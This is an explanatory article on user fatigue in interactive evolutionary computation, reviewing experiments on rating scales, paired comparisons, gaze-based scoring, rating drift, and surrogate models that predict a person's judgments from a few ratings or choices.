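# User fatigue and surrogate fitness models in interactive evolutionary computation

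## How interactive evolution works and why the human evaluator limits it

Interactive evolution is a method of computer search in which a person's ratings or choices determine which designs, images, melodies or programs reproduce. Researchers mostly call it interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), and sometimes interactive genetic algorithm. People have used it since the late 1980s for problems where the quality of a result depends on how it looks or sounds to someone. User fatigue emerged early as a weakness of the method. A computer can produce candidates indefinitely, but the person judging them slows down, becomes less consistent and eventually stops. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to work around this with surrogate models, which learn from a few human judgments and then score candidates in the person's place.

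### Evolutionary search, with and without a person

Ordinary evolutionary search starts from a population of candidates, often random ones. Each candidate has a genotype, the stored information that describes it, and a phenotype, what that information produces. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) describes a program in which 21 numbers determine how a simulated plant branches and grows. To make an offspring, the program copies the parent's numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and randomly changes some of them. Sims found it useful to give each number a one-in-five chance of changing, by up to 0.4 in either direction, so a typical offspring differs from its parent in about four numbers. With two parents, the program most often takes each number from one or the other at random.

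Selection gives variation a direction because candidates with higher fitness leave more offspring. Fitness in biology is the ability to survive and reproduce, but in a search program it is usually a number that a formula, the fitness function, computes for each candidate, such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls over. One round of producing, judging and selecting candidates is called a generation. Genetic algorithms, the best-known family of these methods, commonly keep populations of 100 to 1,000 or more candidates, without anyone needing to look at them.

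*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, defines interactive evolution as evolutionary computation in which a human user replaces the fitness function. Its worked example is SBART, Tatsuo Unemi's program for breeding abstract pictures. SBART shows the user 20 images at a time, each generated by an equation made of arithmetic operations, sines, logarithms and similar functions. The program feeds each pixel's coordinates into the equation and uses the three resulting numbers as hue, lightness and saturation. The user picks the images he or she prefers, and the program alters some parts of their equations and recombines others to draw 20 new pictures. The cycle repeats until the user finds a satisfactory image or has had enough.

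The user never has to read an equation. Sims, whose image program works similarly, remarks that his users usually gave up trying to understand why an expression produced its picture.

Picking favourites is the least demanding way for users to evaluate candidates. In other systems, users rate every candidate, for instance on a scale of five or seven levels. Takagi notes that ratings give the search more information but tire the user more.

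### Where the method came from and why it needs a person

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind to show readers of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) how cumulative selection builds up complex forms. It grew tree-like line drawings, which he called biomorphs, from nine numerical genes. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he describes a screen with a parent in the middle and its slightly different offspring around it. The user clicked on the one to breed from next. Accounts differ on how many drawings the screen showed. An editor's correction to Dawkins's recollection puts the offspring at fourteen, while Bullock (2006) describes a repeated choice among nine drawings. Over the generations, the drawings came to reflect the user's taste.

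Sims brought the idea to computer graphics five years later. He let the genotype itself grow by generating images from symbolic expressions that mutation could lengthen, so no fixed set of parameters limited what a user might find. By the end of the 1990s the method had spread well beyond pictures. Takagi's count of papers by field, which counts a paper on two topics twice, has 42 entries for graphic art and animation, 29 for industrial design, 20 for database retrieval, 17 for music and 14 for hearing-aid fitting. More than half of the entries date from 1998 to 2000. A later review, *A comprehensive survey on interactive evolutionary computation in the first two decades*, adds portfolio selection and pharmaceutical design.

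In all these uses, someone can recognise the goal but cannot write it down. Sims had a person judge the images because he saw no easy way to measure their visual success automatically. Hearing aids are a stronger example because, as Takagi (2002) points out in the Japanese version of the survey, only the wearer knows how well they hear. In conventional fitting, a specialist adjusts the device based on the wearer's responses to pure tones or bands of noise. An interactive search can instead play speech, music or street noise and use the wearer's judgment to guide the settings.

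Interactive evolution is useful where judging a result is much easier than producing it, as an experiment on lighting shows. Takagi and his co-workers asked people to light a computer-generated figure to give a particular impression, by hand and with an interactive genetic algorithm. The algorithm helped people with little or no experience of lighting design. It gave experienced designers no significant benefit, because they already knew what effect they wanted and how to produce it.

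### How many judgments a session contains

Takagi gives 10 or 20 generations as the usual maximum for a human user, because people tire. The number of candidates is also limited to what fits on the screen, since the user has to compare them with one another. Users have to compare sounds and films from memory, which allows even fewer candidates. Because of these limits, Sims kept his populations to between 20 and 40 and bred from only one or two parents at a time.

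With 20 candidates in each generation, a user who rates every candidate gives 200 ratings in 10 generations and 400 in 20. A user who clicks one favourite per generation makes 10 to 20 choices, but is shown the same images over the same session.

A third way is to count comparisons. Choosing one image out of 20 implies that the user preferred it to the other 19, so 20 clicks yield 380 comparisons. This assumes that the user looked at all 19 other images and would have rejected each one in a direct pairing. A user who liked two images equally and clicked the nearer one has supplied a false comparison.

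A count of judgments means little unless we know whether it counts ratings, choices or comparisons. The same half-hour can be described as "a few dozen judgments" or "a few hundred". Sims's plants took between 5 and 20 generations to become acceptable. At his population sizes, that meant displaying 100 to 800 plants and making somewhere between 5 and 40 selections.

Two recent experiments had very different totals even though the unit was the same. In *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection*, Ravizza, Villegas and colleagues (2025) had 24 listeners evolve the frequency response of a pair of headphones. The population held five curves and ran for eight generations. In each generation, listeners compared every curve with one altered version of it, for a total of about 40 paired comparisons per listener. The comparisons and a final round of ratings took half an hour on average. The curves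 became more similar over the generations, and a follow-up group of 22 people rated the best-ranked evolved curve slightly higher than the starting curve (3.74 versus 3.51 on a five-point scale).

In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), nine participants each compared 30 pairs of simulated soft-bodied creatures in each of 20 generations, choosing whichever moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Each person made 600 choices and wrote a reason for each. Most participants reported that the repetition was a burden, though they generally found the task interesting.

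### The gap between a session and a search

*Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) states that a typical evolutionary run without a person needs tens of thousands of evaluations before it produces anything interesting, orders of magnitude more than one user can be expected to give. A low reading of "tens of thousands" is 20,000, which is 50 to 100 times as many as 200 to 400 ratings. It is at least 1,000 times as many as 10 to 20 clicks, although a click and a rating are hardly equivalent. At five seconds per judgment, 400 judgments take 33 minutes and 20,000 take nearly 28 hours.

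Not every task needs to close that gap. Takagi observes that a person searching by taste rarely needs a single best point. Candidates that the user cannot tell apart count as equally good, so the target is a region, and a rough search may reach it early. In one project he describes, children picked the Lego robots whose movements they liked, and populations of nine produced interesting movement after five to seven generations, or about 45 to 63 robots in all. The search is harder when the target is narrow and the space of possibilities is large. The small population that suits the user then slows the search, so it needs more generations, although the user can evaluate only a few.

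In 1991, Sims suggested a possible way around the human evaluator's limits, which was to store the choices people made over many evolutions. He thought it would be difficult to build a system that could generalise from those choices and generate new images to match. Surrogate models are an attempt at this, usually for one user and one session. They are trained on a person's past judgments and score or compare candidates in that person's place. By 2001, Takagi had listed 16 entries on predicting fitness values. In one early scheme, the program scored 200 candidates by their distance from ones the user had already rated and showed the user only the best ten.

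Hornby and Bongard's system, The Approximate User, goes further and runs whole generations between screens. The user marks the preferred designs in a small grid, and the program trains a model on these preferences. It then runs an ordinary evolutionary search for 25 generations, with the model as the fitness function and a population five times the size of the grid. Designs from that search fill the next grid. With a grid of 15 designs, the inner population is 75, so the model evaluates about 1,875 candidates between screens. A session of 20 screens would include 19 of these searches and more than 35,000 model evaluations, the scale of an ordinary evolutionary run. The user would see 300 designs, less than one per cent of the number the model evaluated.

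Takagi had presented interactive evolution as the alternative to modelling people. The older approach in artificial intelligence was to build a model of human evaluation and optimise against it, but he doubted that anyone could model a personal preference perfectly. Interactive evolution avoided the problem by using the person directly, as a black box. A surrogate model reintroduces the problem in an easier form, because the model has to be accurate only for the candidates that the current search produces, and the user can correct it at every screen. It is an empirical question whether a few dozen clicks are enough to make it accurate even for those candidates.

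### What the person has endorsed

Human endorsement means a person's approval of a candidate that the person has examined. A surrogate's high score predicts that approval before anyone has looked at the candidate, and the prediction may be wrong. The animat experiment shows that the two can differ. Miyazaki and colleagues also ran the evolution with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, making the choices. The model was not strictly a surrogate, because it had learned nothing from the participants and worked only from a prompt containing a word such as "adorably". On identical first-generation pairs, it chose the same creature as the participant in 43 per cent of cases for "adorably", 56 per cent for "solemnly" and 62 per cent for "weirdly", compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

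Yet the creatures looked broadly alike whether a person or the model had chosen them. For the word "weirdly", both processes led to bodies that spread wide open. This evidence is thin, because there were only three participants per word and the similarity rests largely on the researchers' own description. The low agreement may also be partly due to participants being inconsistent in their own choices, which the experiment did not test. Still, the result suggests that a model could reproduce someone's general taste while being little better than chance at judging any particular candidate, and a person's endorsement applies to particular candidates.

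When a model selects most of the candidates, how much of the result a person has endorsed depends largely on what counts as the result. A user who breeds a single picture and picks it from the last screen has endorsed that picture, even if the model made thousands of evaluations along the way. But the user has not endorsed the model's rejection of the other candidates, which may have included a picture they would have liked better.

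When a search must deliver a thousand textures for a game or a steady stream of program variants, however, most of the results are supported only by the surrogate model's predictions. Users already have trouble keeping up with such searches. In the interviews for *EvoMaestro* (2026), a tool for steering searches in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites programs, participants felt overwhelmed by the amount of information on screen and still could not tell which strategies the programs were using.

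## What measurements of user fatigue show

Papers on interactive evolution use the word "fatigue" for three different effects. A person may stop before the search has found anything good, which limits the number of judgments. A person who carries on may judge less consistently, giving the same picture a 4 one minute and a 2 the next, which makes each judgment less informative. The person's use of the rating scale may also drift, so that a 4 in generation 2 and a 4 in generation 12 stand for different levels of quality. This drift makes early and late judgments hard to combine, which matters most for a surrogate model trained on all of them together.

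Few experiments have measured user fatigue directly. Researchers usually ran short sessions and asked people afterwards how easy or tiring the interface had been. In this section, a judgment means one rating of one candidate unless noted otherwise.

### How long people keep going

Takagi's limit of 10 to 20 generations is a rule of thumb, and his survey cites no experiment for it. Later papers repeat it with small changes. For example, *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) puts practical use at 10 to 20 generations, or perhaps 30 at most.

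Some people have gone further. In Takagi (1996), *System Optimization Without Numerical Target*, three people evolved filters to restore distorted speech, and all three continued to the 40th generation. Thirty-two other listeners significantly preferred the restored speech to the distorted original, whether the filter came from generation 10, 20 or 40. Takagi reports only comparisons with the original, so we cannot tell whether the last 20 generations improved anything. The people who judged Miyazaki's animats also made 600 choices each.

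Users may run out of time before they run out of patience. Ohsaki and Takagi (1998), in *Improvement of Presenting Interface by Predicting the Evaluation Order*, report that 20 generations of a face-drawing task took about three hours. With 20 faces in each generation, that is 400 ratings at roughly 27 seconds each.

One experiment did let people continue until they were tired. Pallez, Brisson and Baccino (2008), in *Towards a human eye behavior model by applying Data Mining Techniques*, showed 81 people screens of eight coloured squares and asked them to find the lightest. They completed 7,350 screens, an average of 91 each. Most people averaged between half a second and three and a half seconds per screen, so a typical participant spent about five minutes at most looking at colours. But the colours were random and did not improve in response to choices, so participants had less reason to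 continue than someone breeding a picture would have. The researchers used the sessions to study eye movements and did not analyse when people stopped.

### Coarse rating scales

People cannot reliably see the difference between a face worth 62 points out of 100 and one worth 63, so choosing between those scores takes effort and gives the search almost no information. Takagi and his co-workers therefore proposed scales of five or seven levels. These lose some information, since slightly different faces get the same score. When several faces share the top score, the program also cannot identify the best one to carry over into the next generation.

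*Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation* (Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki, 1996) compared a five-level rating scale with a 196-level one. Eighteen people drew faces with an interactive genetic algorithm and, after three generations with each version of the interface, rated how easy it was to enter their judgments. When the faces appeared one at a time, people found five levels significantly easier than 196. Their ease ratings for this five-level version also did not differ significantly from those for a 196-level version that showed all the faces together, so the coarser scale may have partly made up for not seeing the faces side by side.

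In a second test, ten people used both scales. They gave each face a rough score, the program sorted the faces by score, and they then adjusted the scores on the fine scale. They found this significantly easier than using five levels alone. Fine distinctions may be easier to make once the faces are in order.

To measure the effect of coarser ratings, the researchers replaced the person with a formula that scored each face by its distance from a target face. They ran the search for 1,000 generations from ten starting points and compared a fine scale with seven coarser ones of 3 to 15 levels. Over the first 20 generations, the searches approached the target at almost the same rate. Takagi writes that coarse ratings start to slow the search after hundreds of generations, but in his 2001 survey he gives the figure as several tens or hundreds.

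Later accounts stated the finding about people more strongly. In 1996, participants rated how easy it was to enter a score. Ohsaki, Takagi and Ohya (1998) describe the benefit as lower psychological stress, and Takagi, in his survey, calls it a significant reduction in fatigue. But because each run lasted only three generations and everyone used all the versions in turn, the test could not show whether people tire more slowly with a coarse scale.

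The finding that coarse rating scales do little harm to the search also depends on sessions being short. With a surrogate model trained on a few coarse ratings, a search can run for hundreds of generations. The slowdown from coarse ratings may not recur in these longer searches, because the model can give finer scores than the person did, but these simulations do not rule it out.

### Playing sounds one at a time

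Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, tested three ways to help users judge sounds, which they have to compare from memory. Each run had five generations, and in each generation participants rated 20 filtered versions of a short spoken sentence. In the first experiment each person did four runs a day, or 400 ratings, with a break in the middle.

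The researchers compared the usual screen, which had 20 play buttons, with one that had a single play button and moved on to the next sound after each rating. Of the ten people whose answers they analysed, nine found the single button easier to use. Nine also found it less tiring, and the tenth noticed no difference. People completed the five generations significantly faster with the single button. But the researchers asked only about ease and tiredness in this test, not about the quality of the final sound, so people may have saved some of the time by listening less carefully.

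Reducing the number of clicks helped, and so did marking the previous generation's best sound on the screen so that users could replay it as a reference. Of the 12 people with a preference, 11 found the system easier and less tiring with the mark. Reducing monotony also helped, as people found the system easier to operate when the spoken sentence changed with each generation than when it stayed the same. Giving each of the 20 sounds its own sentence had no such benefit, and people judged the final results to be significantly worse than with a single sentence, probably because the sounds were hard to compare.

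Ohsaki and Takagi sorted faces by the ratings a program predicted for them. Sixteen people used the sorted display for five generations and did not find it significantly easier than an unsorted one. The predicted order was no closer to their own order than the unsorted display was. Some said that a very different face among similar ones was easier to rate than a long row of similar faces.

### Paired comparisons

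Many researchers expect choosing the better of two candidates to be less tiring than rating one on a scale. Takagi's survey describes a knockout tournament for moving images, since a person can watch two at once but not 20. The user compares candidates in pairs, and the winners advance until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so a population of *n* needs *n* − 1 comparisons. For 16 candidates that is 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

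The tournament reliably identifies only the winner. Half of the candidates lose their first comparison and get the same score, even though some may have lost only because they met a strong opponent. Even if the user never makes a mistake, the second-best of 16 candidates reaches the final only if the draw puts it in the opposite half from the best one, which happens 8 times in 15. Takagi and Pallez describe a variant in which the user also says how much better the winner is, and the program subtracts that difference from the winner's score to get the loser's. A candidate that loses narrowly to the champion then keeps a high score, but the user must again estimate amounts on a scale.

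Differential evolution, another kind of evolutionary search, doesn't require the user to rank candidates. The program makes one challenger for each candidate by combining it with others in the population, and the user chooses which of the two to keep. The headphone experiment by Ravizza and colleagues worked this way. Takagi and Pallez tested the method with simulated users and found that it became significantly better than the alternatives after about 10 generations on the easiest task and about 40 on harder ones. They considered the reduction in fatigue obvious and left tests with real people for later.

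A comparison may well take less effort than a rating, but an interface that needs many more judgments could still be more tiring overall. A population of 16 needs 16 comparisons per generation, or 320 over 20 generations, while a user who picks one favourite from each screen makes 20 choices.

Paired comparisons remain reliable if a user becomes stricter during a session, because the user's opinion of both candidates drops equally and the choice stays the same. This advantage has little to do with fatigue, and it disappears if the user starts to care about something different.

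### Gaze in place of clicks

With an eye-tracker, users might not have to judge candidates deliberately. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user fatigue in IEC* (Pallez, Collard and colleagues, 2007) proposes calculating each candidate's score from the user's gaze, on the assumption that people look more at candidates they consider better. The score is α*d* + β*t* + γ*p*, where *d* is the time spent looking at the candidate, *t* is the number of times the gaze moves to it and *p* is the user's average pupil diameter. Researchers have to find the weights α, β and γ by experiment.

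In their first test, Pallez and colleagues asked users to breed brighter colours. An eye-tracker was too expensive, so users moved a mouse to wherever they were looking, and the program left out the pupil term. The researchers estimated that tracking gaze would at least double the number of generations a person could complete, but they had no quantitative results to support this.

The later experiment with 81 people used a real eye-tracker. Pallez and colleagues trained a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to sort the coloured squares into five brightness classes from the gaze data. It was right 28.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent by chance. This is a poor result, but it understates how useful the model could be to a search. The model wrongly labelled many squares as darkest, but a search mainly needs to find the best candidates.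 Of the squares it placed in the lightest class, 68 per cent belonged to one of the two lightest classes, compared with 40 per cent by chance.

So gaze carries some information, at least when people are looking for something specific. The experiment does not show that gaze would reveal which picture someone likes, since people may also stare at a picture because it is strange. It also did not involve evolution or compare how tiring looking and clicking are.

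Pallez and colleagues also suggested using the eye-tracker to detect fatigue. A user who spends less time on each screen, or whose gaze moves between candidates less often, may be getting bored. But they point out that the user may instead be getting close to a good solution and need less time to decide.

### Random noise

*User Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2011) treats fatigue as a problem of consistency. It argues that a search can find what a user likes best only while the ratings match the user's preferences, and that a tired user's ratings will probably send the search in the wrong direction.

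Takagi and colleagues measured how consistently a person rated faces, but they tested only one person. They took 20 faces from each of generations 1, 10 and 20 of a search, and had the person rate every face five times in shuffled order, 300 ratings in all. The spread of the five ratings, which showed how much the person's judgment of a face fluctuated, followed a similar pattern for all three generations. This suggests that faces from later generations were not much harder to rate consistently. It does not show whether the person became less consistent as the session went on, because the researchers grouped the ratings by the generation a face came from, not by when the person gave them.

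They then added random errors of this size to the simulated search. Coarse and fine scales still performed almost equally well over the first 20 generations. Takagi's survey cites this work to support the broader claim that evolutionary search is robust to ordinary fluctuation in ratings. The support is limited because the errors were based on one person and the main comparison was between scales, not between searches with and without noise. The simulated errors were also independent and did not grow over time, so the simulation left out any effect of a tiring user.

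Still, a search will probably tolerate random errors. A rating that is too high by chance may let a mediocre face reproduce, but its offspring are rated in the next generation and are unlikely to be overrated too. Such errors slow the search but don't push it in any particular direction. They also tend to cancel out when a model learns from many ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 independent ratings has a standard error of 0.2 points.

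### A moving scale

Averaging more ratings from each generation does not reduce a steady shift in how strictly a person rates. If someone becomes stricter by a tenth of a point in each generation, a face that would have received a 4 in generation 2 receives a 3 in generation 12.

A uniform drop in ratings does no harm if the program compares only faces on the same screen, because their order stays the same. It causes problems when the program compares ratings from different generations, as a surrogate model trained on the whole session does. Later candidates tend to resemble one another and to be better than earlier ones. If their ratings are too low, the model may learn to predict lower fitness for the features that made them better.

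Takagi's survey notes that users can rate the same candidate differently in different generations, and describes the discrepancy as noise in a model's training data. "Noise" is misleading if the ratings shift in a consistent direction, because more data will not remove the shift. Researchers have since tried to correct for the discrepancy by converting ratings to an absolute scale.

A user's rating scale can shift without any fatigue, and some systems require it to. Todoroki and Takagi told most of their participants to give the worst sound in every generation the lowest score and the best sound the highest. A 5 therefore means "best on this screen", and a sound that earned a 5 in the first generation could earn a 2 in the fifth. *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Pei and Takagi, 2018) explains that a relative scale is useful because, on an absolute scale,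 candidates would score low in early generations and high in later ones, leaving fewer differences within a screen for selection to use.

A user's criteria can also change during the search. Many of Ohsaki and Takagi's participants said they gave particular weight to certain parts of a face, and the researchers suspected that these weights shifted. For example, someone might compare eyes until most faces had similar ones, then compare mouths. That is a sensible way to search, but a model trained on the early ratings would have learned mostly about eyes. Todoroki and Takagi describe a less helpful change, in which users lose their basis for comparison after many evaluations and begin to rate imprecisely. Neither study measured how often users' criteria change. When Ohsaki and Takagi compared two displays, they showed people the same recorded sets of faces regardless of their ratings, because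 they thought it almost impossible for anyone to keep exactly the same standard in mind.

None of these experiments tracked how a person's consistency changed over a session. A direct test would have people rate the same ten faces twice near the beginning and twice near the end, mixed in with new ones. The disagreement between two ratings given close together would measure noise, and the difference between the early and late averages would measure drift. This would add 30 ratings to a session of 200 to 400. Repeating the test after a rest would help identify the cause, since drift from tiredness should largely disappear, while a change in what the person is looking for may well remain. The same test would suit people who label the outputs of AI systems, which is similarly repetitive work.

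## How a surrogate model is built from a few human judgments

A session of interactive evolution usually yields a few hundred judgments at most. A dress with just six features and four options for each has 4,096 versions, so a surrogate model has to score many candidates that the person has never seen. To do this, it must assume something about the person's taste. A mild assumption is that the person likes similar candidates about equally. A stronger one is that each feature adds a fixed amount to a candidate's appeal, whatever the other features are. Strong assumptions let the model learn from fewer judgments, but they cause systematic errors wherever they are false. Distance-based methods, which assume least, learn mainly from ratings. Most of the other methods below learn from comparisons of two candidates.

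### Scoring by distance

The simplest surrogate models predict that a person will rate a new candidate much like the rated candidates closest to it. The program treats each candidate's parameters as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance between candidates. The early scheme that scored 200 candidates and showed the best ten worked this way. Takagi also describes a refinement that groups new candidates around the rated ones and predicts scores within each group. When the user only clicks favourites, the program can score each of the other candidates by its distance from the favourites instead of giving them all zero. This gives the selection step more information without extra effort from the user.

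Plain distance weights all parameters equally, although some matter more to people than others. Takagi points out that the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression a face makes much more than the hair and nose do. Suppose a user gives a face the highest score, and the program has to score two variants, one with eyebrows that differ by three units and one with hair that differs by four. By plain distance, the variant with different eyebrows is closer to the original and gets the higher score. If one unit of eyebrow matters as much to the user as three units of hair, the distances become 9 and 4, and the variant with different hair scores higher.

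A weighted distance corrects this:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √( Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² )

Here *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the values of parameter *i* in the two candidates, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of that parameter. The weights are hard to learn because early in a session there may be more weights than ratings. Takagi describes a project on cartoon faces that instead measured distance in a "psychological space". The project built this space by multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match how different they seem to people. Building the map also requires human judgments, but other people could provide them before the session, as long as people who like different faces still agree on which faces look alike.

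Two problems remain even with the right weights. *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a University of Illinois patent on a later method, illustrates them with candidates on a line, where each candidate's true score equals its position. The user has rated candidates at 40, 42 and 45, and the program scores a new one at 41 by averaging the scores of these three neighbours. The new candidate gets 42.3, so it ranks above the one at 42 even though its true score is lower.

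The other problem is that such a model can't predict a score higher than the best rating so far. If the program copies the nearest rating, candidates at 46 and 60 both get 45, so the predicted scores don't steer the search toward the better one. This is a serious fault in a program meant to find things the user hasn't seen yet. The limit also offers some protection, because the search can't get a higher predicted score by moving far from the candidates the user has judged.

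### From choices to a synthetic fitness

Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, built a surrogate model from comparisons instead of ratings. The user sees two candidates at a time and picks the better one, or answers that they are equal or too hard to tell apart. A knockout tournament determines which pairs appear. The model's predictions, which the paper calls "synthetic fitness", can extend to candidates the user hasn't judged.

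The program records each choice as an arrow from the winner to the loser. The arrows form a partial order, in which some candidates rank above others and many pairs have no known order. For each candidate *v*, the program counts the candidates it can reach by following arrows forwards, δ(*v*), and backwards, φ(*v*). The candidate's estimated fitness is δ(*v*) − φ(*v*), and sorting by this number gives a full ranking. When the user calls two candidates equal, each takes on the other's wins and losses.

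For example, suppose a user compares six faces that differ in three features and makes five choices: A over B, C over D, E over F, A over C, and A over E. Face A beats C directly and D indirectly, because C beat D. It ranks above all five others and below none, so it scores 5. Face D ranks below A and C and above none, so it scores −2.

| Face | Heavy eyebrows | Smile | Long hair | Score after five choices | Score after a contradictory sixth choice |
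|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 5 | 3 |
| B | yes | no | no | −1 | −2 |
| C | no | yes | no | 0 | −2 |
| D | no | no | no | −2 | 5 |
| E | no | yes | yes | 0 | −1 |
| F | no | no | yes | −2 | −3 |

The ranking already contains guesses. B scores higher than D, although the user never compared them. B lost to the winner in the first round, so nobody knows how it would have done against the rest.

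Llorà and colleagues then used the ranking to train a version of the support vector machine that predicts numbers, so that they could score faces the user hadn't seen. Training finds the flattest function that stays within a set distance, ε, of the training scores. In its linear form, the function is a weighted sum of the candidate's features. The scores can be rough because the search uses only their order.

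Ordinary least squares is easier to work out by hand and shows the same idea. Fitting it to the scores after five choices gives heavy eyebrows a weight of 3, a smile 3.3 and long hair 0. The unseen face with the highest predicted score therefore has heavy eyebrows, a smile and long hair. The model predicts the user will like it as much as A, because hair length appears not to matter.

With only three features, the program could score every possible face. With more, it has to search, and Llorà and colleagues used a compact genetic algorithm. The algorithm stores the probability that each bit of a candidate should be 1, rather than a population of candidates. Each probability starts at 0.5. The algorithm uses these probabilities to draw two random candidates, compares their synthetic fitness and, wherever their bits differ, shifts the probabilities slightly towards the winner's bits. After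 many rounds, the program draws new candidates from the final probabilities and mixes them with an equal number that the user has seen before. The user judges this mix in the next tournament.

### Contradictory choices

Because old candidates return, the user can contradict an earlier choice. Suppose face D comes back, and the user prefers it to A. The user has now put A above C, C above D, and D above A. The arrows form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three choices. The program breaks the cycle by deleting its oldest choice, C over D.

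This one click moves D from joint last to first. Least squares now gives a smile a weight of 0, heavy eyebrows −1 and long hair −3.5, so the program would stop favouring smiling faces and start avoiding long hair. A cycle would matter much less after 100 choices than after six, but the model steers the search from the first few choices.

Deleting the oldest choice makes sense if the user's taste has changed, but deleting the newest makes more sense if the user was tired and clicked carelessly. A cycle could result from either. The University of Illinois patent also suggests resolving contradictions statistically or by asking the user again, which would help separate slips from changes of mind but require more judgments.

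The patent also measures consistency by the proportion of candidates judged so far that are in cycles. In the example, three of the six faces are in a cycle. However, the absence of cycles is weak evidence of consistency. A single knockout tournament cannot produce a cycle, because the loser of each comparison drops out, so even a user who clicked at random through the first tournament would appear perfectly consistent.

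### How well the synthetic fitness worked

Llorà and colleagues tested their method on OneMax, a standard problem in which each candidate is a string of 0s and 1s and its fitness is the number of 1s. According to the University of Illinois patent, one person with no experience of evolutionary search made the judgments through a web page, without knowing the underlying problem. They completed ten runs at each of eight string lengths, from 4 to 32 bits. The method needed between one-seventh and one-third as many human evaluations as an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm.

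The figure for the ordinary algorithm came from theory, so the same person did not use both methods. OneMax also suits a linear model perfectly, since every bit adds the same amount to the fitness. In simulations with a string of *l* bits, such a model needed about *l* + 2 scored examples to put all possible strings in the right order, or 34 for the longest strings in the test. People's tastes are rarely so simple. A colour that suits one collar may look wrong with another, and the model then also needs weights for combinations of features, of which a 32-bit string has 496 even if only pairs of bits are counted.

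In a second test, people used the method to tune a speech synthesiser that joins recorded fragments of speech, adjusting the weights the program used to choose the fragments. Only 2 of 15 runs ended with an unresolved contradiction, which the patent describes as a marked improvement in consistency over an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm. People may have found better candidates easier to compare. But a method that asks for fewer comparisons also gives people fewer chances to contradict themselves, so the number of contradictions alone cannot show that their judgment improved.

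### Scores or comparisons

The synthetic fitness is a fitness predictor because it gives every candidate a score. A comparator instead takes two candidates and predicts which one the person would prefer. Hornby and Bongard built The Approximate User in both forms.

A fitness predictor can rank 200 candidates with 200 scores, while comparing every pair would take 19,900 comparisons. An evolutionary search doesn't always need the full ranking, though. In tournament selection, the program draws two candidates at random and breeds from the better one, so choosing a parent takes only one comparison.

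A comparator can learn from ratings too if the program converts each generation's ratings into comparisons, which avoids the problem of a moving scale. Twenty ratings give up to 190 comparisons, but these contain no more information than the ratings. Predictors of absolute scores can still be useful. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* reports that four fuzzy rules predicted users' scores correctly 77 per cent of the time.

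A comparator's predictions can contradict one another, as a person's choices can. It may predict A over B, B over C, and C over A. It may also change its prediction when the same two candidates appear in the opposite order, unless its design prevents this. A model that gives each candidate a single score can't produce these contradictions.

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, learns scores from comparisons. If A has a score of *a* and B has a score of *b*, then:

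*P*(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

The probability that the person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the person prefers A half the time. A one-point lead for A raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. The program looks for the scores that make the person's choices most probable. If it calculates the scores from the candidates' features, it can also predict choices between candidates that the person hasn't seen.

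Contradictory choices do not need to be deleted, because the model allows for people sometimes choosing the lower-scoring candidate. Given only the cycle of A over C, C over D, and D over A, it assigns all three the same score. A candidate that has never lost is a bigger problem, because raising its score always improves the model's fit, which makes its best-fitting score infinite. Every knockout tournament produces an unbeaten winner, so a program that learns from so few choices needs a penalty on extreme scores.

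The model assumes that a single scale explains all of a person's choices, and that two candidates with a given difference in score are equally hard to tell apart throughout the session. In its basic form, it therefore gives a careless click in generation 20 the same weight as a careful one in generation 2.

In *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual's Uncertain Fitness*, Gong, Sun and Yuan let users give a range when they are unsure of an exact score, and use these ratings to calculate the probability that a user prefers one candidate to another. Suppose a user rates dress A between 60 and 80 and dress B between 50 and 70, and the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in each range. A is certain to be better if its value is above 70 or B's is below 60, which covers three quarters of the cases. In the remaining quarter, each dress is equally likely to be better. A is therefore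 better with a probability of 87.5 per cent, and the program chooses it as a parent with that probability. The range records the user's doubt, which would otherwise have to be estimated from inconsistent choices, but the user has to enter two numbers for each candidate.

### Choosing which pair to show

A program can learn more from the same number of comparisons by choosing its pairs carefully. Suppose a user has preferred a red circle to a blue square. One model that fits this choice predicts that the user likes red, and another predicts that the user likes circles. Showing the user a red square and a blue circle would help decide between the models because they predict opposite choices, whereas both predict the same choice between another red circle and another blue square.

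This is called active querying. Its use in interactive evolution grew out of research on inferring how hidden systems work. Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, evolved a population of possible models of the hidden system alongside a population of tests to run on it. A test could be selected for revealing new information about the system. They applied the approach to simple abstract machines in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2005), where the algorithm again proposed its own training data.

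Schmidt and Lipson (2006) applied the idea to interactive evolution in *Actively probing and modeling users in interactive coevolution*. Here the hidden system is the user's taste, and a test is a set of candidates to judge. The program keeps several models that fit the choices so far and shows the user the pair of candidates on which the models disagree most. Either choice shows that some of the models are wrong, and the program can replace or retrain them.

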